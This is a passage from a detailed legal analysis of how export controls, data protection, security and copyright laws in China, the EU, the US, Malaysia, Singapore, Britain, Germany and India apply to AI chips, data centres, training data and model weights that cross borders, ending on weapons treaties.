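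A company might also try to leave China. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent, as 荣 recounts.

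Companies must now register when the owner or controller of technology in China becomes foreign. ChinaTalk regards this as a rule made for cases like Manus, and expects that moving abroad would no longer help companies escape Chinese jurisdiction. That is convincing if the code or the engineers are still in China when the foreign buyer appears, or if the company moved them out without the required licence. It is less convincing for a company that lawfully moved everything out years before, because it no longer has any technology in China whose owner could change. The government would have to rely on its investment rules instead.

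### Chinese claims over foreign goods

The catalogue therefore relies mostly on territory, the least disputed basis of jurisdiction. For dual-use items, China also regulates conduct abroad. In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list and barred people outside China from transferring dual-use items of Chinese origin to them (MOFCOM, 2026). A Malaysian trader who resold such an item to one of these organisations would break Chinese law, just as he might break American law by reselling a chip.

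In October 2025 the ministry had made a much larger claim over rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and some steps in making chips. Under its Announcement No. 61, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese materials made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The usual American *de minimis* threshold is 25 per cent. The announcement also covered rare-earth products that foreigners made with Chinese technology, whatever their content, following the same logic as the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry planned to decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

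The European Community argued in 1982 that goods have no nationality. If that is right, the Chinese rule is open to the same objection as the American ones. China claims jurisdiction over magnets made abroad with Chinese methods, so it can hardly argue that the United States breaks international law by claiming jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American tools, even if China can say that its rule was a response in kind.

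The ministry suspended the rare-earth rules on 7 November 2025, after a trade truce with the United States and before the 0.1 per cent threshold was due to take effect that December. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026. Unless the ministry has extended it, foreign companies have needed these licences since that date.

The draft catalogue contains no comparable claim of jurisdiction over AI. A Malaysian company that adapts the published weights of Kimi K3 and sells the result in Indonesia would not need a Chinese licence, no matter how much of the new model came from Kimi K3.

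## What can the European Union and the states that host data centres control?

A French developer that emails a large model's weights to a customer in Malaysia is exporting them under European Union law, but it usually needs no licence. The Union defines exports broadly, while its list of controlled items includes few of the things that AI developers send abroad. Malaysia has full authority over the data centres on its soil, but in early December 2026 it had hardly any rules on who could use them.

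### What counts as an export from the Union

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, covers dual-use goods, software and technology. It applies directly in every member state, but national authorities decide on licences. Goods count as exports when they leave the European Union's customs territory. Sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the Union, or making it available in electronic form to people there, also counts as an export.

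Model weights fit this definition whether they count as software or technology, so the American dispute over which they are matters less in Europe. A developer in Lyon that lets anyone download its weights makes them available abroad, which means an open-weight release is also an export.

Online access to a model is harder to classify. A customer in Toronto can query a model on a server in Paris without getting a copy of the software, and it is unclear whether "making available" covers this or requires a copy. The surrounding words favour the second reading, since they describe ways of sending something. The preamble also discusses transmissions to a cloud, which suggests a file that moves to a server. Still, European exporters have less to rely on than American ones, who can cite BIS's published explanation that a release must reveal the technology.

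If a Chinese company rents H100s in Frankfurt, nobody exports the chips, but the weights it trains there leave the Union when it downloads them. The exporter is normally whoever decides to transmit the file. However, if the export contract gives a party outside the Union the right to dispose of the item, the regulation treats the party established in the Union as the exporter. On a strict reading, the Frankfurt operator could therefore be the exporter of the model, even if it has never seen it. The operator would answer that its contract is only for machine time and that there is no contract for the model.

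### The list and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An export needs a licence if the item appears in Annex I of the regulation. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the Union's official summary, describes the annex as based on internationally agreed controls. Most of the annex's entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all EU states. China, Malaysia and Singapore are not members.

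Members of this non-binding arrangement change its lists by consensus, so Russia can block any new control, including one that other members want mainly because of Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, agreeing on controls for new technologies became difficult. Several members, including Spain, France and Britain, then added controls on items such as quantum computers to their national law.

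An update of Annex I that took effect in November 2025 included items on which the Wassenaar states had failed to agree. It added quantum computers, more chip-making equipment and some advanced integrated circuits, but no entry for model weights. A model might still be covered indirectly if its developer designed it specially for a listed item, such as a missile guidance system. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for a listed item, and the notes to the list exclude most software and technology in the public domain.

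The list's main entry for computers also suits AI badly. Whether it covers a server depends partly on the server's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A manufacturer can leave out most of the 64-bit circuitry and produce a chip that trains models faster but scores lower on this measure.

The Commission can amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states or the Union have accepted under treaties or as members of export control groups, so it could not add model weights just because it considered them dangerous. The 2025 update rested on commitments that member states had made even though the export control group as a whole had not adopted the controls. Adding weights would require a similar basis, unless the Union amended the regulation itself.

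A member state can act sooner. Article 9 allows it to control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Commission then publishes its national list. The first compilation of these lists appeared on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). If France listed the weights of large models, a French developer would need a French licence to send them to Malaysia. A German developer would need a licence only if the German authorities told it that its weights might be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. France could also require a licence for a transfer to Germany if the developer knew that the weights would go on to Malaysia unaltered. Otherwise, files and goods move freely within the Union, except for a short list of very sensitive items.

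### Dangerous uses, brokers and technical help

Article 4 contains the Union's main catch-all control. An unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A developer in Lyon that learns a buyer wants its model for a biological weapon therefore cannot lawfully send the weights without notifying the authorities. The developer of an open model knows only that some unknown person might misuse it, which hardly counts as being aware of an intended use.

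The article also covers some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The item has to become part of listed military equipment or help to produce it. Weights installed in a drone would qualify, but weights that help an army analyse intelligence probably would not. The definition of an embargo requires a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The Union's embargo on China arguably doesn't meet this definition, because it goes back to a declaration by the European Council in June 1989.

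The regulation also applies to brokers who work from the Union. A trader in Rotterdam who arranges for listed chips to go from Malaysia to China is covered, even though the chips never enter Europe. He needs a licence only if the authorities inform him of one of the dangerous uses in Article 4, but if he already knows of one, he must notify them. A trader in Malaysia who makes the same deal is not covered. European jurisdiction thus depends on where the broker works, while the American rules on resale apply to the chip wherever it goes.

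The regulation defines "technical assistance" to include "any other technical service", even by electronic means, so the term could cover renting out chips. But the assistance must relate to a listed item, unless a member state has extended the rule, and the provider must know of a dangerous use or have been told of one by the authorities. The exceptions, such as one for basic installation and maintenance of equipment that already has an export licence, suggest that the drafters were thinking of help with an item that the recipient has. The rule more clearly covers a French engineer who helps a foreign laboratory set up listed computers for weapons research, whether she works from France or travels to the laboratory.

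The Dual-Use Regulation therefore requires no licence when a Chinese company trains an ordinary chatbot in Frankfurt, however many chips the company rents. The chip supplier may still need an American licence.

### Control on arrival

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reaches further abroad than the Dual-Use Regulation, but it applies to models and systems that enter the Union's market or affect people there. Under Article 2, it covers a provider in any country that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union's market, whether as a download or through an online connection. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). An American company that sells French customers access to such a model is covered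 even if the weights stay in the United States, regardless of whether that access counts as an export.

A second rule covers AI systems whose output people use in the Union. If a Munich employer sends job applications to a firm in Malaysia that runs its own AI system there to rank the applicants, the Act can apply to that firm even if it has never sold the system in Europe. The rule does not cover general-purpose models as such.

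Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them dates from 2 August 2026. For example, they must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS used for weights.

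None of these rules requires a licence to export a model. A European regulator can force a dangerous product off the European market, but these rules do not let it stop sales elsewhere. If the developer in Lyon sells a model only to Malaysian customers, it has not placed that model on the Union's market, and Article 2 gives the Commission no power to stop the sale. The duty to protect a model against theft makes it less likely that the model will leave the Union without authorisation, but this duty applies only if the Act already covers the model for some other reason.

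The Act may indirectly affect the models that people outside the Union receive. Schwab and colleagues report that some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the European paperwork for Europe alone. Others argue that the safety measures in the Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, so developers who sign the code will find it cheaper to use the same safeguards worldwide. The second view is more convincing for changes made in training than for filters, which a company can switch off for customers in another country. If the Act does not lead developers to use these safeguards abroad, few other jurisdictions could make them do so. In a sample of twenty jurisdictions that excluded the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that only the Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

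### Malaysia's permit for chips

A state that hosts a data centre can inspect the site or seize the chips without asking another government, if its own law gives officials the power.

The *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, requires a person to notify the ministry 30 days before any export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips if he knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will serve a "restricted activity". The Strategic Trade Act 2010 defines this as activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in it. If the authorities allow the shipment, he then applies for a permit. This legal text is narrower than the ministry's announcement on 14 July 2025 that all exports, transhipment and transit of these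 chips would need a permit with immediate effect, as reported in The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, someone with no such knowledge or suspicion need not notify anyone. It also notes that the directive covers chips from any country. The announcement therefore covered more uses than the directive, but chips from fewer countries.

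The *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry asks companies to submit an assessment form whenever a chip meets the technical specification, without mentioning weapons. A Malaysian trader who wants to send H100s to a Chinese online shop would have to submit the form under the guideline, even though the directive's wording would not require any notification. A guideline should not be able to create an offence that the Act does not contain. But few traders are likely to test this, since a company that knowingly breaks the notification duty can be fined up to 20 million ringgit and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

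The specification uses the American measure of total processing performance (TPP) and covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones. Applicants for a permit must also enclose a reexport licence from the country of origin. For an American chip, Malaysian customs officers and courts therefore support the US licence requirement, while acting under Malaysian law. The directive has no end date. The World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records a July 2026 notification in which Malaysia listed the permit as in force.

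### Chips that stay in Malaysia

The permit applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. A Chinese company that rents this capacity does not move any chips across the border, so it needs no permit.

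On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of investigating a company that bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 1 December he told Parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips and had asked the United States for a list (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

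The Malaysian government plans to require data centres to report their electricity use and the number of chips they import. Johari said the requirement would cover only chips subject to American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). If the final law keeps that limit, BIS could change which chips the Malaysian requirement covers by changing its own regulations. The Digital Ministry expects to put a separate data centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

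Even a reporting duty may not reveal who uses the computing power. In a colocation centre, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post notes that such landlords may know little about the ultimate users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. The law would have to make tenants report as well.

Malaysia's government has already tried to influence who gets space in data centres. After BIS put the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List in late November, the trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. This instruction went further than the American listing, which controls supplies to the firms. It is unclear what penalty, if any, an operator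 would face for ignoring the instruction, but most have good reason to comply because they need permits and electricity from the government.

### Singapore's different position

Singapore has distinguished more clearly between its own law and American law. "We do not enforce America's export controls", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026, adding that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round them (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The authorities are investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singaporean law, particularly suspected false declarations about server transactions (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

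Singapore can punish a false declaration without adopting the American rule that motivated the lie. But it cannot use this ground against a company that truthfully declares its servers and rents them to a Chinese customer. Singapore's strategic goods statute, which has its own lists and a catch-all provision for weapons of mass destruction, does not cover ordinary commercial rentals either.

Wong also said that Singapore was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", mainly by sharing information. American officials need Singapore's consent to act there, so how much they can do will depend on the mechanism's terms. Singapore also needs information from the United States. It had asked for help with its own investigation, and Wong said that it had not received all of the information.

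### The operator's home state

If a company from a third state runs the data centre, that state may also have a claim to jurisdiction based on the company's nationality. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, checked the sources by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing. By the third quarter of 2024 they had a sample of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Because few projects disclose how many chips they have, they used investment as a rough substitute for computing power.

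| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China, including projects inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment. Their share of investment is very uncertain because some operators are unidentified. It would stay at 48 per cent if none of those operators were American and rise to 84 per cent if all were. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share of investment at about 53 per cent, but their estimate seems to count Chinese companies' projects inside China as foreign. Without those projects, the foreign share would be about 49 per cent.

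Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's computing power. They add the 54 per cent located in the United States to 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The 54 per cent figure comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that the biggest technology companies run, so it probably overstates the American share of all computing power. The 48 per cent figure comes from a sample that includes planned projects and has little information on China. Richardson and colleagues call their result a rough initial estimate that may be too high.

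Even if the percentage were correct, it would not measure control. The study records where an operator has its headquarters, but a separate Malaysian company may hold the lease and employ the staff in Malaysia. The United States would then have to act mainly through the American parent. The study also counts both cloud providers and companies that only run the building as operators, although a cloud provider can close a customer's account and a building operator may be able to do little except cut the power.

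Richardson and colleagues accept that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates, and they expect the United States would have to negotiate with host states. They also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Choosing a local operator would not free such projects from American law, because every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed chips.

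## When do data and copyright laws apply to training data or a model that crosses a border?

Export controls depend mainly on what an item can do and who will use it. Data protection law depends on whom information is about, and copyright on who owns it. A developer in Lyon that wants to train a chatbot in Malaysia on two million customer letters usually needs no export licence. But data protection law restricts uploading the letters, because they contain names, addresses and complaints about other people.

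### Personal data on its way to a foreign data centre

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a company that processes personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union must comply wherever the processing happens. The Lyon developer therefore remains subject to the GDPR while its model trains in Malaysia. Article 3 also covers companies with no establishment in the Union if they serve people of any nationality there, as DeepSeek did, or if their processing relates to monitoring those people's behaviour there.

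The reference to monitoring can greatly extend the GDPR's reach. In the Clearview case, decided under Britain's version of the GDPR, the higher tribunal held that the company's processing related to monitoring even though its clients did the monitoring. But an American laboratory that copies European forum posts to train a model, and has no European customers, may fall outside Article 3. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, does not regard all online collection of personal data as monitoring. It considers why the company wants the data, and in particular whether the company then analyses or profiles people's behaviour.

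Chapter V of the GDPR adds conditions for transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area, but the GDPR does not define "transfer". According to guidelines that the EDPB completed in February 2023, a transfer occurs when someone subject to the GDPR sends personal data, or makes it available, to a separate controller or processor in such a country. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf.

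If the Lyon developer rents chips from a Malaysian company, it transfers the letters to that company, which processes them on its behalf. The developer also makes a transfer if it uploads the letters to a Malaysian subsidiary, but not if it uploads them to its own branch, because the branch is part of the same company. It must still keep the letters secure at the branch.

European regulators treat remote access to personal data from outside Europe as a transfer, even if the data stays on a European server. A contractor in Malaysia who reads personal letters on a server in Lyon therefore receives a transfer. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data was properly protected there. TikTok said it would appeal. In the United States, export lawyers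 still disagree about whether remote access to a model is an export.

The simplest lawful basis for a transfer is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects personal data adequately. Malaysia has no such decision, so the developer would normally sign standard contract clauses with the data centre. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, the developer must also check whether local law, especially on government access to data, would prevent the data centre from complying with those clauses. If so, the developer must add safeguards.

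Encryption is the usual safeguard, but it works better for storage than for training, because a chip normally has to compute on readable data. The EDPB has said it cannot think of an effective technical measure when a cloud provider needs readable data and the foreign government's powers of access go too far. The developer might then have to anonymise the letters or train in Europe. The GDPR also allows transfers with explicit consent, but few companies could get that from two million customers.

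If someone steals the letters in Malaysia, the customers may want compensation as well as a fine. Okamura, Yatsunami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* that scholars have studied such claims far less than regulators' penalties. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, but there may be no single place if the system splits each file among servers in several countries. Okamura and colleagues would let the law chosen in the parties' contract govern claims outside the contract too. That should work between the developer and the data centre, but it is less attractive for a customer, who has no contract with the data centre and had no real say in the developer's terms.

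### Can weights be personal data?

Suppose the developer deletes the letters after training and sends only the weights to a Malaysian partner. Chapter V applies to this transfer only if the weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's privacy authority argued that large language models store none, because they keep only statistical relationships between fragments of words.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. It is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by questioning it, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant evidence includes how the developer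 filtered the training data and how well the model withstood test attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct records. A model designed to give information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

Under this test, whether a model is anonymous depends partly on who gets it. If only the developer's employees can query it, through a filter, the risk that someone extracts personal data may be insignificant. A recipient of the weights can remove the filter, ask millions of questions and examine the parameters directly. The same weights might therefore count as anonymous inside the company and as personal data once the company publishes them.

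The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because that depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. The case did not concern AI, but the Malaysian partner could rely on it to argue that it cannot identify any of the letter writers. That argument is weak if the model repeats names and addresses. The Lyon developer could not safely rely on the partner's inability to identify the writers either, because the Court judged the sender's duty to inform people from the sender's own position. The Court does not appear to have ruled on model weights.

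If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict where the developer sends them, although training on the letters still had to be lawful. If the weights are personal data, giving them to the Malaysian partner is a transfer, and the two companies need the standard clauses or another basis in Chapter V.

The transfer rules are harder to apply to an open-weight release, because the developer cannot sign contractual clauses with unknown downloaders. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish woman who had put her church colleagues' details on a web page had not transferred them abroad merely because people in other countries could open it. Publishing weights on a European server might fall outside Chapter V of the GDPR for the same reason. But the case concerned an older law and a much smaller internet, and publication would still need a lawful basis under the rest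 of the GDPR. Online access to a model raises fewer difficulties. A private user in Malaysia is ordinarily neither a controller nor a processor, so sending them an answer is not a transfer, even if it contains someone's address.

### Data as a security risk

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Since 8 April 2025, however, a Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) has limited access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to sensitive data about Americans. It also limits access by "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries and foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons.

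China's procedure applies to data exports to any country. The largest or most sensitive exports need a government security assessment under provisions issued in March 2024 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The table gives the main thresholds for companies that do not run critical infrastructure.

| Type of data | The US rule applies above | China requires an assessment from |
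|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | 10,000 people, as sensitive personal information |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | 10,000 people, if it tracks their movements |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Ordinary identifiers | 100,000 people, for listed combinations | 1,000,000 people |
| "Important data" | No such category | Any amount |

The US count covers the preceding twelve months, while the Chinese count restarts each January. Smaller data exports from China may still need a standard contract or a certificate.

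The American rule depends more on who owns a data centre than on where it is. Suppose a hospital group in Ohio wants to train a model in Malaysia on the health records of 12,000 American patients. It can generally do so if the data centre's operator is Malaysian-owned. If a Chinese company owns half the operator, the group must first meet federal security requirements that limit the operator's access to the data. If the records include the genomes of more than 100 patients, the group cannot use that operator at all. The rule still applies if the data is anonymised or encrypted, whereas the GDPR does not cover properly anonymised data.

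The Justice Department also gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans and sells access worldwide, including to covered persons. If the company knows or should know that customers can extract the training data from the chatbot, selling access to covered persons is a prohibited data sale. Like the EDPB's test, this one depends on whether the data can be recovered.

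A Hangzhou developer that wants to send important data to Malaysia first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the CAC through the CAC's provincial office. The CAC considers the purpose of the export, the volume and sensitivity of the data, and the law and security at the destination. It normally has 45 working days from accepting the application to decide, though it can extend this period, and an approval lasts three years. The developer need not treat its data as important unless an authority has told it to or has published a description that covers the data. Letting a foreign company consult data on a server in China also counts as an export. The assessment covers only the data, so sending a model trained on it would be a separate matter under the draft technology catalogue.

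Restrictions like these can conflict with trade-agreement clauses on the free flow of data.

### Why copyright follows the place of training

International treaties require most states to protect foreign authors, but each state does so under its own law and for acts on its own territory. A developer that copies a British photograph onto a server in Virginia is therefore subject to American copyright law for that copy. Training involves copying the whole data set, usually several times, and the law of the country where this happens determines whether it is lawful. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2025) calls this a loophole, because a developer can train a model in a permissive country and then sell it in countries where the same training would have infringed copyright.

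The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England because its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained partly on Getty's pictures. Stability did not deny copying them, but said that it had not done so in the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty found it hard to establish what had happened where, partly because Stability had kept few records. Stability's witnesses then testified convincingly that all the training had taken place on cloud servers abroad, and Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) stresses that the location of the training defeated the claim even though Stability was a British company with developers in Britain. International law would let Britain regulate its own companies' copying abroad, but Parliament has not extended copyright that far.

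Training a model in the United States does not guarantee protection from copyright claims. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that two federal judges accepted in 2025 that training language models could be fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. One did not extend this to a library of pirated books. In 2026 an appeals court rejected fair use for ROSS, a legal search tool trained on material from a publisher it competed with, but the court did not decide the question for generative AI.

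A court can also hear a case about training abroad and apply foreign copyright law. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. According to the court's press release, which DATEV reprinted, a German statute on collecting societies gave it jurisdiction over the copying in the United States. It applied American law to that copying and rejected fair use because Suno's model had produced music substantially similar to the originals. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy six musical works in the United States to train such a model.

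The judgment was not final in July. Few claimants could copy GEMA's approach, because the statute gives this advantage only to collecting societies. German courts can fine Suno, but they would need American help to collect from its assets in the United States.

The Delhi High Court has treated AI training on foreign servers as partly Indian. In July 2026 it rejected OpenAI's argument that the court lacked jurisdiction over the news agency ANI's copyright claim because the servers were abroad. The court called storage on American servers a "terminal link" in a chain that began with copying works from India and ended with answers to Indian users, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). It worried that developers could otherwise evade Indian copyright by moving their servers. The court still refused ANI an interim order, and the case continues.

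### Does an imported model contain a copy?

Getty also made an argument that did not depend on where the training took place. Under section 27(3) of the British copyright statute, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an article, that people imported it by downloading it, and that making it in the United Kingdom would have involved unlawful copying.

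On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Downloaded weights could therefore count as an import. But the judge held that a product is not a copy merely because copies were used to make it, and that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (quoted in Sidley, *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*).

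The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, and her order records that she had not ruled on the abandoned training claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. If Getty wins, a company that imports foreign-trained weights for its business could be liable in Britain, provided it knew or had reason to believe they were an infringing copy. British copyright law would then indirectly affect training abroad.

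A week after the High Court's decision, the Munich court reached a different result in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA's lawyers had used simple questions to ask OpenAI's chatbot for the lyrics of nine German songs, without web search, and received largely recognisable text. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), treats a model's memorisation of lyrics as copying. The court considered the lyrics to be contained in the model's parameters even if nobody can point to a separate file. It held that the German exception for text and data mining, which allows a developer to copy works to prepare a training set, does not cover these copies inside the model.

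OpenAI kept the models on several European servers, including some in Germany. If the Munich court is right, copying weights onto a German server also copies any songs the model has memorised, wherever the model was trained. In Suno's case, the servers belonged to an outside provider that keeps machines close to users for speed. A provider's technical decision about where to store a model may therefore bring the model under German copyright law.

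OpenAI appealed, and the higher court had not decided the case by the end of July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*. The Munich judges declined to ask the Court of Justice for guidance. They cited a Hungarian case already pending there, C-250/25, which raises similar questions, according to IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

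The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its pictures, whereas GEMA had lyrics that the model could repeat. A British claimant with similar evidence might persuade a court that a particular model contains a copy. But such evidence is laborious to collect. Against Suno, GEMA entered the same prompt, including the original lyrics, 176 times for one song and chose the output that showed the similarity most clearly. The court ruled out coincidence because the music was long and complex. This evidence supports a finding about six works, but it does not show how much of the rest of the training set the model retained.

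### The case for extending copyright abroad

The European Union has tried to close Rättzén's loophole. The AI Act requires providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting authors' refusals to allow text and data mining. Its preamble says this requirement applies wherever the training took place. Supporters argue that developers should not profit in Europe from copying that European law would forbid, and that developers who train in Europe should not have to compete with those who avoid EU rules by training elsewhere.

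In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) advises Britain not to follow the EU AI Act in applying copyright rules to models trained abroad. He argues that such rules fit badly with international law and the territorial nature of copyright, and that the Act's version has an uncertain legal basis. He also expects a British rule to discourage investment and restrict access to advanced models. The Act's text gives good reason to doubt that its rule reaches training abroad. The binding article requires AI providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not ordinarily regulate copying outside the EU. The claim about foreign training appears in the preamble, which cannot create a duty by itself.

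His objection from international law seems weaker than his practical one, because states often set conditions on products they let into their markets, and a rule limited to models sold in Britain would have a territorial link. The practical problem is that a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries. Rättzén, who is more sympathetic to authors, also warns that developers could face conflicting demands if every market applied its own copyright law to the same training run. Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, so a developer might withhold a model there rather than retrain it.

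Rättzén suggests a treaty modelled on patent law, which already lets the owner of a patented process stop imports of products made by that process abroad. States could agree on a similar right for models. Until they do, the country where users receive a model's answers has the strongest claim to apply its copyright law, because any copying in those answers happens at least partly on its territory. But regulating outputs doesn't help an author whose work was used to train a model that never reproduces it.

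### People, security and owners

The GDPR protects the people described in the data, while copyright protects the owners of works. The American bulk-data rule and much of China's procedure protect state security, mainly by keeping data from foreign governments that might use it for espionage or blackmail. None of these laws has a general test for what a finished model can do. A developer who trained a model on licensed textbooks and public research may send it across a border without breaking any of them, even if the model gives expert help with biological weapons. A harmless music generator may still infringe copyright in Germany if it has memorised a pop song.

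A developer can buy a licence from GEMA, sign standard clauses with a Malaysian data centre, or move its patients' records to an operator with no Chinese owner. Each of these remedies can make the transfer lawful without changing what the model can do.

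## Which transfers does international law oblige states to prevent?

Governments can mostly choose whether to restrict access to AI chips. The United States could stop requiring licences for AI chips sold to ordinary Chinese companies without breaking any weapons treaty, and Malaysia breaks none by letting those companies rent chips in its data centres. Governments have less choice where biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are involved, because nearly every state has joined treaties against their spread. Those treaties predate modern AI and do not mention it, so whether they oblige a state to stop a transfer depends on whether supplying a model or a chip counts as helping someone to get such a weapon.

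### What the weapons treaties forbid

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Biological Weapons Convention* reports 189 states parties to the treaty, which took effect in 1975. Under Article III, a party may not transfer banned agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery to any recipient. It also may not "in any way" assist a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire them. Read literally, the ban on assistance does not cover help for a terrorist group, but in 2006 the parties declared that Article III covers any recipient, including those below the level of the state. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces this declaration. It does not amend the treaty, but lawyers take such agreements into account when interpreting one. The parties also declared that the ban applies to new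 developments in every relevant field of science, so a state cannot argue that AI is exempt because it was not foreseen in 1972.

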